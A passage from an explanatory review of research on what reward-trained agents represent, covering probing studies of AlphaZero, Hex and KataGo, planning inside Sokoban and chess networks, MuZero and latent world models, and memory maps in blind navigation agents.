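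The choice of concepts made this outcome likely. Most of Stockfish's scores were included because its programmers thought they would help it win, and human players name the patterns they find useful. Facts irrelevant to the result would better test surplus knowledge. For example, AlphaZero's input includes a count of the moves played so far, which has little to do with which side has the better position. If a probe could read that count from the last layers more easily than from an untrained network, the count would be a small piece of decodable surplus knowledge.

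The information the network needs also depends on the search it works with. McGrath and colleagues looked at the most extreme 0.05% of the probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In 12 of those positions, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture itself.

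McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts and found that the networks preferred different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. This bears on the Othello argument, where one commenter expected all fully trained players to converge on the same solution. Two of the networks gave 86% and 89% of their probability to moving a pawn to a6, while the other two gave 89% and 93% to moving a knight to f6. Chess theory rates the replies as about equally good, so the reward gave no basis for favouring either. But when the researchers repeated the probing on a second run, concepts developed in much the same way as in the first. After a million training steps, the networks differed less in what they represented, as far as these probes could detect, than in how they played. This would be expected if strong play required the concepts but not a particular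 reply.

#### The researchers' doubts

McGrath and colleagues raise several objections to their own method. No value of R² between 0 and 1 marks the point at which a network has a concept. A score for threats combines the threats on the board with Stockfish's weighting of how serious they are, so a poor result could mean that the network misses the threats or weighs them differently. A probe might also be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept, and testing on new positions can't rule this out if the correlation holds there too.

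The usual remedy is to intervene, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. Suppose a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook that could capture the queen. If a researcher moves the queen to safety, the king is in check, so two concepts have changed. The researcher could edit the activations instead, but this might put the network in a state that no real position produces, and its output might then be meaningless. The probing results for chess therefore show only what can be decoded from the network, and the fitted weights show only that several of these concepts vary together with v.

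### Representation and use in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, came closer to testing whether an agent uses what it represents. They studied an AlphaZero-style program that Andy Jones had trained to play Hex on a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to build a chain from top to bottom, and White from left to right. Stones never move once placed, and draws are impossible. Playing Black, the program won 92% of its games against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of that size.

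Strategy guides for Hex describe patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, two stones of one colour that could join through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. Lovering and colleagues tested seven patterns that help the player who has them and two that mark cells not worth playing, such as dead cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them.

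For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards. Some contained the pattern among random enemy stones, and others had the same stones scattered. They trained linear probes to tell the two kinds apart. As a control, they applied the same rearrangement of cells to every board and trained probes on the network's activations for these scrambled boards. The scrambled boards held the same information but made no sense as Hex positions, so a probe that did equally well on them would not be relying on the network's knowledge of the game. Hewitt and Liang's control changes the labels instead of the boards.

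The behavioural tests put the agent in positions where it had to use the pattern or lose. In the test for the bridge, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the agent has to fill the other. The tests had to be this strict because AlphaZero's reward is the same for a quick win and a slow one. From one winning position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games against itself. When Lovering and colleagues tested the agent in positions that allowed it more choice, it used the patterns less often, but it could just have found a longer way to win.

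By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win, and the probes detected most of them much better on real boards than on scrambled ones. The patterns for ladders, a kind of running fight along the edge, were an exception. Probes detected them easily even on scrambled boards, perhaps because there are few ways to place them. A high score for ladders is therefore weak evidence about what the network had learned.

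#### Which came first

The agent began to pass the behavioural tests about halfway through training. On average, its results on these tests began to improve before the probe results did, and both levelled off at about the same time. The full program passed the behavioural tests before the network alone did.

This order makes sense because the agent has two parts, a search and a network. The search has the rules, so it can discover during a game that filling the other cell of a bridge saves the connection, even if nothing in the network represents bridges. Training then moves the network's first guess towards the search's choice, and the network comes to represent the pattern. Lovering and colleagues describe concepts as starting in the search and passing into the network. They point out that the network could instead have learned the patterns first, by predicting results. An agent without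 a search would have to learn them that way.

The probes may also have lagged behind what the network had learned. The correct moves began to stand out from the others in its output well before the agent passed the tests, so it had already learned something useful. Lovering and colleagues suspected that this was the layout of the board, which the network isn't given. It receives the cells as a flat list that doesn't show which ones touch. To test this, they compared the weights that the first layer had learned for each cell. By the fifteenth of 20 saved copies, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours, and later all of them were for a time. The network had learned the board's geometry from game results and the moves its search preferred. However, the geometry began to appear only about halfway through training, after the first behavioural improvements, so it can't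 explain the early progress.

The chess results are compatible with this order. Concepts began to contribute to v at about the time that probes could read them. But the network computes v without a search, so this comparison could not have shown whether the search used a concept before the network represented it.

Both studies found human concepts, and the ones that bear on the next move seem to sit close to the part of the network that chooses it. In Hex, probes detect a pattern best in the last layers if using it would win the game at once, and in the middle layers if it would only help later. Lovering and colleagues see a similar division in the chess results, with check readable in high layers and imbalance in lower ones, though they call that comparison informal. Neither study edited activations, and Lovering and colleagues note that they did not check whether the network misplayed on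 the same boards where it failed to represent a pattern. All of their tests required the agent to stop a chain that was about to win.

#### Cells that don't matter

Of the concepts in the two studies, dead cells in Hex come closest to something an agent can safely ignore. In a close game, an agent needs to know which cells are dead, because a move in one wastes a turn and may lose. Once the game is won, a wasted turn makes no difference. Trained agents played useless moves in 25% of the tests for dead-cell patterns, and probes detected these patterns less well than most others. Lovering and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero has no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the result.

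This fits the expectation that reward training teaches a fact only to the extent that knowing it increases reward. It isn't conclusive, because working out whether a cell is dead is hard in general, and a network might learn a difficult concept poorly even if knowing it would increase reward. Training a version of the agent with a small penalty for every move would distinguish between the two explanations. If its knowledge of dead cells improved, the original reward was the cause, and if it didn't, the concept was probably too hard.

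### Concepts that people don't have

A probe can find only concepts that a researcher has labelled. If AlphaZero plays better than any human, some of what it knows may have no human name, and probing for a list of concepts from Stockfish would miss it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such knowledge from the chess network and teach it to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and represents it as a direction in the network's activations.

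To find these directions without labels, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search. In a given position, the search yields the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considered and rejected. The researchers ran the positions along both lines through the network, which gave activations z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for a rejected one. They then looked for a list of weights w such that

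w · z⁺ is higher than w · z⁻

at each step along the lines, and among all such lists they chose the one with the smallest total weight. This tends to set most of the weights to zero. If AlphaZero chose a line because it makes the pieces more active, for instance, w should pick out activations that go up with activity. For plans that prevent something, the inequality runs the other way. The researchers added rejected lines that branched off at later moves, so that w had to satisfy more conditions, and left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about the same.

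Many such directions would be noise or would represent something every chess player knows, so the researchers kept only those that passed two filters. One filter tested whether the concept could be taught. The researchers gave another AI agent, which did not know the concept, example positions in which it applied, and kept the concept if the agent then improved faster at playing similar positions. The agent did not improve when the examples were chosen with a random direction.

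The other filter was novelty, based on a comparison of AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In two late layers, the activations varied in more directions for AlphaZero's games than for the human games, even though AlphaZero's board positions were slightly less varied by the same measure. The researchers searched those layers and kept concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones. This is indirect evidence of novelty, because a direction absent from the human games could still represent an idea that a grandmaster would recognise, in a kind of position that grandmasters rarely reach.

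In one example from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and moves its forces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes the pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept behind it as, roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

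Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried positions built around the concepts. After studying examples of AlphaZero's moves, they found its choices more often than before. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players come to a position with fixed ideas about which principles apply, whereas AlphaZero formed its own links between positions and concepts.

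With only four players, the study is a proof of concept. It compared the players with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement could come from practice with the format or a better feel for AlphaZero's general style, rather than from learning the particular concept. Players were scored on agreement with AlphaZero, which is a good standard only where AlphaZero is right. The method also assumes that the network encodes each concept as a single direction, so it will miss any encoded in a more complicated way.

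Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's knowledge with what people know. Even if every concept they found was new to the grandmasters, none of those concepts needs to go beyond what the reward required. Their method starts from the difference between lines that AlphaZero prefers and lines that it rejects, and the teachability filter then discards anything that doesn't help an agent play. Both steps therefore select concepts that are relevant to winning.

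### What superhuman Go programs miss

Go provides contrary evidence that strong programs can lack simple concepts. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture an opponent's connected group by filling every empty point next to it. Beginners soon learn about the ladder, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. The outcome depends on whether a stone of the group's own color stands in its path. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier research which found that ELF OpenGo, an open version of AlphaZero for Go, had only partly mastered ladders despite its strength.

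KataGo, an open-source Go program that also learns by self-play, had a more serious gap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, which it did in more than 97% of games with KataGo running at superhuman settings. The opponent did not play Go well in general. Its most effective method was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo tended to play elsewhere until it was too late to save the ring. The method also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

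People find the idea simple because a ring of stones obeys the same rule as any other group. KataGo also had more help than AlphaZero in learning this, since its training includes an auxiliary loss for predicting which player will own each point at the end of the game. Whether a large group is about to die is as relevant to the result as any fact in Go. Self-play may explain why KataGo still had this blind spot. Its reward depended on its opponent, which was a copy of KataGo with the same blind spot. If neither side tries to surround a ring, the ring's safety seldom decides the game, so KataGo gets little training in judging it. On this account, KataGo learned roughly what its reward required in self-play, and the attackers led it into games where a ring's safety decided the result.

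KataGo's losses alone don't show whether its network represents the danger to the ring. Its activations might contain this information in a form that the rest of the network fails to use. A probe for the number of empty points next to a ring, trained on positions from the attack, would help test this.

Attempts to fix this weakness give some idea of how specific the missing knowledge is. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the problem. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them. The third replaced KataGo's usual network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but each lost to new attackers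 trained against it, and most of the reliable new attacks again involved a ring. The extra training rewarded knowledge about rings, and the programs learned to handle the rings they had met without acquiring the general rule that lets a human player deal with a new one.

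## Do planning agents learn how their world works?

AlphaZero doesn't have to learn what a move does, because its search applies the rules of the game. Most agents aren't given such rules, so to plan they must learn from experience what their actions lead to. Some use a separate model for this, but some of the most detailed evidence of planning in a reward-trained agent comes from one that has no separate model.

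### Sokoban and time to think

In Sokoban, the puzzle from the second section, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, and a push fails if a wall or another box is in the way. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The reward formula has no term for walls or corners, but an agent that ignored them would rarely finish a level.

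In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on this game. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of activations for each square. Each update changes a square's activations based on those of nearby squares and a summary of the whole grid. The main version has three layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move. The network is model-free, and its training adjusts only a policy and a value function.

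After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. An agent with a built-in component for simulating the future solved 84%. The DRC's performance fell by only 3.5% when Guez and colleagues tested it with seven boxes, more than it had seen in training.

The researchers then tested whether the agent could use extra time to compute. At the start of each episode, they blocked the agent's actions for up to ten steps while the network kept running. The board did not change, so the network received no new information, but the agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

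Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. In their view, a planner should handle new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. The DRC did all three. They deliberately left open what happens inside the network, which Bush and colleagues set out to examine.

### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and probed it for two labels on each square of the board. The first, described in the second section, is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square. The second is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square. Either label can also be "never".

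The smaller probes had 160 weights and used only the activations for the square in question, while the larger ones had 1,440 weights and used the three-by-three block of squares centered on it. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the raw board. The table gives macro F1 scores for the network's middle layer, averaged from the scores they published for each answer.

| Fact about a square | Agent, one square | Raw board, one square | Agent, 3×3 block | Raw board, 3×3 block |
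|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next push of a box off it | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Player's next step onto it | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Giving the probes the neighbouring squares as well doubled their scores on the raw board but hardly changed their scores on the agent's activations. The network had already collected the relevant information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerned.

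Bush and colleagues didn't compare these probes with probes of an untrained network, but they did probe copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The probes' scores rose over this period, so the architecture alone can't explain them. Copies with higher scores also gained more from extra thinking time.

The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a sequence of timed moves, such as left on the next step and up on the one after. Probes for the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though they had 10,240 weights and used a whole layer of the network. The agent's plan seems to be more like a map with arrows showing where each box will go but not when.

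#### How the plan changes

Bush and colleagues could draw this map at each tick by running the one-square probe on every square. The arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once.

In one level, the first plan was to push a box by a short route down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, the arrows had shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the first plan was to push two boxes to the same target, and the network later redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. They chose the examples from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, so the examples show that such revisions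 happen but not how often.

A measurement over 1,000 episodes gives broader support. The researchers held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, and probed it after each tick. The probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became steadily more accurate, although the board had not changed. This suggests that extra time helps because the network uses it to improve its plan.

#### Changing the plan

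Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the plan by editing the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of each square on the short path. They also added the weights for stepping onto a square to the activations of the first square on the long path. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long path. Between 90% and 99% of edits succeeded, depending on the layer.

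In another 200 levels, the edits were meant to make the agent push a box along an unnecessarily long route. They succeeded in 56% of cases when made in the first layer, 73% in the second and 81% in the third.

Random edits of similar size also sent the player along the long path in about 30% of cases, though the rate varied widely between random edits. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where random edits succeeded only 4% of the time.

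### The same test on harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC and ran similar tests on levels that an agent can't solve by always making the push that looks best at the moment. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

They also tried a more precise edit than just adding the weights for a direction. They raised the probe's score for that direction to a chosen value and set its scores for the other answers to zero. On average, the box then moved in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. In many of the failures, the push would have trapped the box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%.

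Edits to the player's path worked much less often, 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% on the more generous count. In Bush and colleagues' levels, such edits had been the more successful kind. The difference may come from the levels. Where a player has two open paths to the same place, changing the path doesn't affect the rest of the solution. On a hard level, the player's route depends on which box it must push next and from which side, so an edit to the route conflicts with the plan for the boxes. Bush and colleagues had suggested, from the kinds of mistakes they saw in the maps, that the agent plans for the boxes first and fits its own steps around them.

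#### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level, even though every step lowers its score by at least 0.01 points. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The researchers then trained an agent that was penalized less for standing still than for moving. It stood still for more of the steps in which it made no progress, but the total number of such steps stayed the same. The agent seems to have learned to delay pushes that it can't undo until it has a better plan.

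Forcing the agent to think longer has a similar effect. Six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels where a badly placed first box can block the rest, the agent without extra time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

#### Does it search?

Bush and colleagues say the agent's procedure resembles a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. But Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for a process that generates several plans, estimates how good each one is and picks the best. They couldn't find a separate value for each plan in the activations, and thinking time did not help most on the levels where a standard search algorithm has to examine the most positions. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense and may instead improve a single plan by rules of thumb.

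A later study from the same group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), narrows this disagreement by examining the network's weights as well as its activations. For each direction, certain activations at a square are high if a box there will move that way. The weights that connect neighbouring squares extend these activations step by step, forward from boxes and backward from targets. When a route hits an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. The network therefore does discard bad routes, but through competition between activations on the map rather than by comparing complete plans.

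### From plans to rules

A world model must cover actions that the agent would never take, so representing a plan is not enough to have one. The labels for the Sokoban probes came from what the agent went on to do. A probe that predicts them therefore shows only that the network represents the future along the course the agent will choose, including where the boxes will be. Suppose the door agent from the first section represents that it will walk to the mat and pick up the key. It then knows its plan, but to have a world model it must also represent what would happen if it pushed the door without the key.

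The behavioural results from Guez and colleagues are compatible with either kind of knowledge. Bush and colleagues show that the agent forms a plan and uses it, and their examples of revised plans suggest slightly more. A network that drops a route because a box would block a corridor must be sensitive to what boxes do in corridors, even though the agent never made the push. The failure of edits that would have trapped a box also suggests this sensitivity, but Taufeeque and colleagues offer a less interesting explanation. They edited only one square at a time, so activations for other squares may have contradicted the edit.

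The strongest evidence of a general rule comes from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The weights that extend a route encode how each action changes a position, such as a push to the right moving a box one square to the right. The paper describes this as part of a learned transition model, a model of how one state leads to the next. The network learned this part from reward alone, without being trained to predict next states.

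The architecture helped, though, because a DRC applies the same weights at every square, so a rule it learns in one corner applies everywhere. This may be why the network's core also works on larger boards. The final part accepts only a 10×10 grid, but when Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read out the agent's next action, the rest of the network solved levels as large as 13×17. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of similar planning in a network without recurrence, which also treats all squares alike until its last stage. Its plans for the boxes became clearest around the tenth layer, and its plans for the player around the sixteenth.

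How far ahead an agent plans seems to depend on the game. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They found little sign of a plan for the rest of the episode, but they could use probes to predict which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. In Sokoban, nothing moves unless the player moves it, so a plan made 50 steps in advance can still be good when the agent carries it out. A long plan is less useful in Mini PacMan because the ghosts can spoil it. These are early results from one agent, but they are what one would expect if agents trained on reward learned to plan only as far ahead as is useful.

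#### Look-ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero is a similar case in a game with an opponent. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied its network without the search, so any look-ahead had to happen in a single pass. They replaced the activations for one square at a time with activations from another position and measured how much the network's choice of move changed. Replacing the activations for squares involved in the best move two turns later had an unusually large effect. Some parts of the network passed information between these squares and the squares of the immediate move. In positions with one clearly best line, a small probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

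*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed up this work and found signs of look-ahead as far as seven moves, and evidence that the network considers more than one line. The effect varied greatly between positions.

Like the Sokoban probes, these experiments find representations of particular future moves. These include an opponent's reply, so the network represents more than its own future moves. But the experiments concentrate on strong lines of play and don't test whether the network could predict the result of a pointless move. The network can probably distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, as AlphaZero's can, but that doesn't show that it represents the board after each move.

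### MuZero's model

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns a separate model from experience. Bush and colleagues cite a comparison in which DRC agents outperform MuZero in Sokoban, so a separate model is not always an advantage. But it helps researchers test whether an agent has learned how its world works, because they can run the model on its own and compare its predictions with what happens.

Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020). It has three parts:

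s₀ = h(observations)

(r_k, s_k) = g(s_(k−1), a_k)

(p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)

The first function, h, turns recent observations into a list of numbers, s₀. The second, g, takes such a list and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and a new list. The third, f, gives a probability for each next action and an estimate of the reward to come. The search looks ahead by applying g repeatedly with different actions, without ever having to produce a picture of the future.

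Training takes a stretch of past play, feeds the actions from it into g one after another, and reduces

the sum over k of [error in r_k + error in v_k + error in p_k]

plus a penalty on large weights. The target for r_k is the reward that the agent received at that step, and the target for v_k is an estimate of the reward still to come from there, or the final result in a board game. As in AlphaZero, the target for p_k comes from the search.

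No term in this sum compares s_k with the true state of the world or with the next observation, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't help it predict reward, value or policy. This applies the idea of value equivalence from the first section.

The training data also limit the model. Training applies g only to actions that the agent took, so the model mostly learns from the agent's usual play. The search applies g to other actions too, but p guides it mostly towards actions that the agent might have taken anyway. An agent can therefore play well with a model that would fail on other kinds of play.

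#### Away from the usual play

*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using trained models to estimate how much reward various policies would earn, including policies unlike the ones that had produced the training data. The models could not reliably evaluate these unfamiliar policies. This limits planning, because a search improves on a policy by finding something better than what the agent already does, and it has little room to do that if the model is accurate only for the agent's current behavior.

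This is a stricter test than reading facts from activations, and it bears directly on surplus knowledge. MuZero is trained to predict only reward, value and policy, yet its models predicted even value inaccurately when the policy changed. An accurate model of how the environment behaves would have worked for any policy, so what these agents learned about the consequences of actions depended on their own policies.

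In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero to reconstruct observations from its model's states. This let them see what the states contained and display the futures the model predicted in two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku, and three Atari games. The predictions became less accurate the further ahead the model ran, and they were more accurate in the board games than in the Atari games. MuZero still played well, and Guei and colleagues credit the search with correcting many of the model's errors.

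They trained the model with two auxiliary losses, one for reconstructing observations and one that pulled the predicted states towards the states computed from real observations. Both push the model to keep details that MuZero's own objective would let it drop, so the details it got right can't be credited to reward alone. The remaining errors are informative because they persisted despite this extra help.

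### High reward with inaccurate predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, directly compared reward with the model's accuracy. They used three simple control tasks, in which an agent swings up a pendulum, balances a pole on a moving cart, or reaches for a target with a two-jointed arm. A model that can't predict these tasks probably can't predict much harder ones.

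Latent rollout consistency compares two versions of a future state inside the network: one the model predicts from the present using only the list of actions, and one the network encodes from observations of what actually happens. The score is the R² between them, given as a percentage.

The study covers three systems, two of them trained with reward. TD-MPC2 learns to predict reward, value and its own encoding of the next observation. DreamerV3 learns from reward and also learns to reconstruct its observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own encoding of the next observation, without any reward, and a separate planner uses it after training. The table gives the scores for predictions ten steps ahead in the cart-and-pole task.

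| System | Reward shapes the model | Given the true state | Given images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 97.4% | 29.6% |
| DreamerV3 | Yes, with reconstruction | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| LeWM | No | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The reward-trained systems could solve tasks even when their predictions were very inaccurate. In the most striking case, TD-MPC2 received one image at a time plus the true speeds of the cart and pole. It earned 865 points, almost as many as the version that received the full state (878), but its consistency 30 steps ahead was only 5%, compared with 83.4% for the full-state version. LeWM, by contrast, made consistent predictions from images alone, but its planner earned only 151 points.

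Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that reward-trained systems may find shortcuts that suit the task, or that the policy and value networks may hold predictive information that the model lacks. The result is also less surprising because DreamerV3 chooses its actions at test time with a learned policy, without using its model's predictions. LeWM has no such policy, so errors in its predictions directly affect its actions.

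The comparison with LeWM is not entirely fair to reward training. All the systems were tested on the same set of episodes with random actions. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random play, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 had learned from their own attempts at the task. Part of the gap may therefore come from unfamiliar situations, as with MuZero. Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole gap, because the reward-trained systems did well on the same episodes when they received the true state.

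Much of the difficulty was in working out speeds, which a single image doesn't show. The researchers froze each system and trained nonlinear probes to predict the physical state. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Across the systems and tasks, errors were mostly between 0% and 7% for positions but between 3% and 22% for speeds. Supplying the true speeds raised TD-MPC2's ten-step consistency from 29.6% to 80.8%, but the agent earned nearly the same reward without these more accurate predictions.

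Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that all such models fail in this way. In one experiment, they gave a planner the true simulator and added errors to its predictions of the next state, but left its view of the present state intact. The planner's reward fell as the errors grew, while a probe for the present state still scored perfectly. A probe can therefore show that an agent represents the present state accurately without showing that it can predict the next one.

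### Models that learn to predict the screen

Unlike MuZero, the two learned Atari simulators from the second section, IRIS and DIAMOND, are trained mainly to predict the next frame. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the symbols that follow. DIAMOND starts from noise and refines it into the next frame. Neither can leave out an object just because it doesn't affect reward, since every object is part of the frame.

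*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* probed IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout, in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Linear probes predicted the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.999. They predicted the ball's position less accurately, with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND for its horizontal position, and 0.58 and 0.57 for its vertical position. Nonlinear probes improved R² by at most 0.10. Both kinds of probe located the ball more accurately in Pong, perhaps because it has no bricks.

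The near-perfect results are the least informative. A probe on Breakout's raw pixels also predicted the paddle's position and the game score with an R² above 0.998, so the simulators only had to preserve that information. The results for the ball are more informative, because a probe on raw pixels did worse than guessing the average. The untrained-network control is harder to interpret, because its R² was below −1 for everything, including the paddle and the game score. Untrained networks in AtariARI preserved a good deal of such information, so this control may have been too easy to beat.

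The part of IRIS that predicts the future also contributed little to these scores. A probe could already find the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83 from the component that compresses each frame, and the predictor raised this by only 0.02. These probes are good evidence that the simulators represent the state of the game. They can't show how well the simulators represent its rules, because they used single frames and tested where the ball was rather than where it was going.

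Shifting the IRIS predictor's activations along the probe direction for the paddle, as described in the second section, changed its predictions about 16 times as much as the same shift for the ball. The study reports no shifts in random directions for comparison, so some of this effect may come from disturbing the network at all. In another test, which replaced one part of the frame at a time, IRIS's predictions depended most on a corner containing the score and some of the bricks. A simulator has to get the score's digits right to draw the next frame, even though a player can ignore them without losing anything.

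## What do agents with bodies learn about space and physical properties?

A Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step, but a robot can't see through walls or tell what an object weighs before handling it. If a probe can accurately decode a floor plan or an object's size from a robot's activations, the network must have computed it from earlier observations rather than copied it from the current input.

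### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents with no camera or sense of touch to walk to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. At each step, an agent received the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading, all measured from where it had started. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. The agent used an ordinary recurrent network with no component designed for maps and a hidden state of 3,072 numbers.

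The agent earned 2.5 points for stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal. At every other step, it earned the distance by which it had shortened the shortest walkable route to the goal, minus 0.001. An agent that enters a dead end thus loses reward even if it gets closer to the goal in a straight line, so the layout of the house is an indirectly relevant variable. The training signal also carries more information about the layout than a reward only for arriving would, although the agent never receives the reward as an input.

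In 18 houses that it had not seen in training, the agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Its path efficiency, which compares its route with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. Wijmans and colleagues compared it with a simple program that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Even when they specified which way it should turn at each wall, the program's efficiency was only 46%. An agent with a depth camera, from earlier work, succeeded about as often as the blind agent (94.0%) but took shorter routes (83.0% efficiency).

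#### Collisions and long memories

The blind agent spent most of its time near walls, which it could find only by bumping into them. No sensor reported a collision, but the agent could detect one by comparing its position before and after a forward move. A linear probe on its hidden state predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A probe restricted to the 10 most useful of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers still scored 96%. The researchers compare this with 50% for random guessing, but always predicting the more common outcome would score higher unless exactly half of the agent's actions caused collisions.

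Detecting a collision takes only a step or two of memory. To find out how much more the agent used, Wijmans and colleagues cleared its hidden state and rebuilt it from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, by which point the agent had walked 89 metres on average. This test puts the agent in a situation it never met in training, since its memory starts in the middle of a walk, so the researchers also trained agents whose memory was limited from the start. These did better than the first agent under the same limits, but even those with 256 steps of memory, the longest that was practical to train, did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

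#### One agent's memory in another

A long memory could still be just a list of past moves, which would help little in finding a better route. To test whether the memory was more like a map, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent walk to its goal, then copied its final hidden state into a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent had the same architecture and reward, and it had learned to navigate with a copied memory from the start of each episode.

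The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. Not all of this rise came from the memory, because the researchers had to leave out episodes in which the first agent never arrived. The fairer comparison is with second agents that started with either a blank memory or the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path. Second agents that started with the trained agent's memory scored 13 points higher than both. The untrained network's memory was no better than a blank one, so the useful information came from training, not the architecture.

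The copied memory helped just as much when the second agent had to walk from the goal back to the start. The first agent's reward did not depend on knowing the way back once it had arrived. But it might have had to turn round at any moment on the way there, so remembering where it had been was useful until the last step. The first agent never made the return trip, and the second had to learn how to use the memory it received, so the experiment shows that the memory contains enough information for the return journey, but not that the first agent could have used it.

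Some of the second agent's shortcuts crossed parts of a room that the first agent had never visited. In episodes where the first agent's route was less efficient than average, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on that route, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the first agent's memory includes guesses about open space. But the second agent might have supplied some of these guesses, since it had also trained in hundreds of houses and could have learned that the middle of a room is usually empty.

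#### Drawing the floor plan

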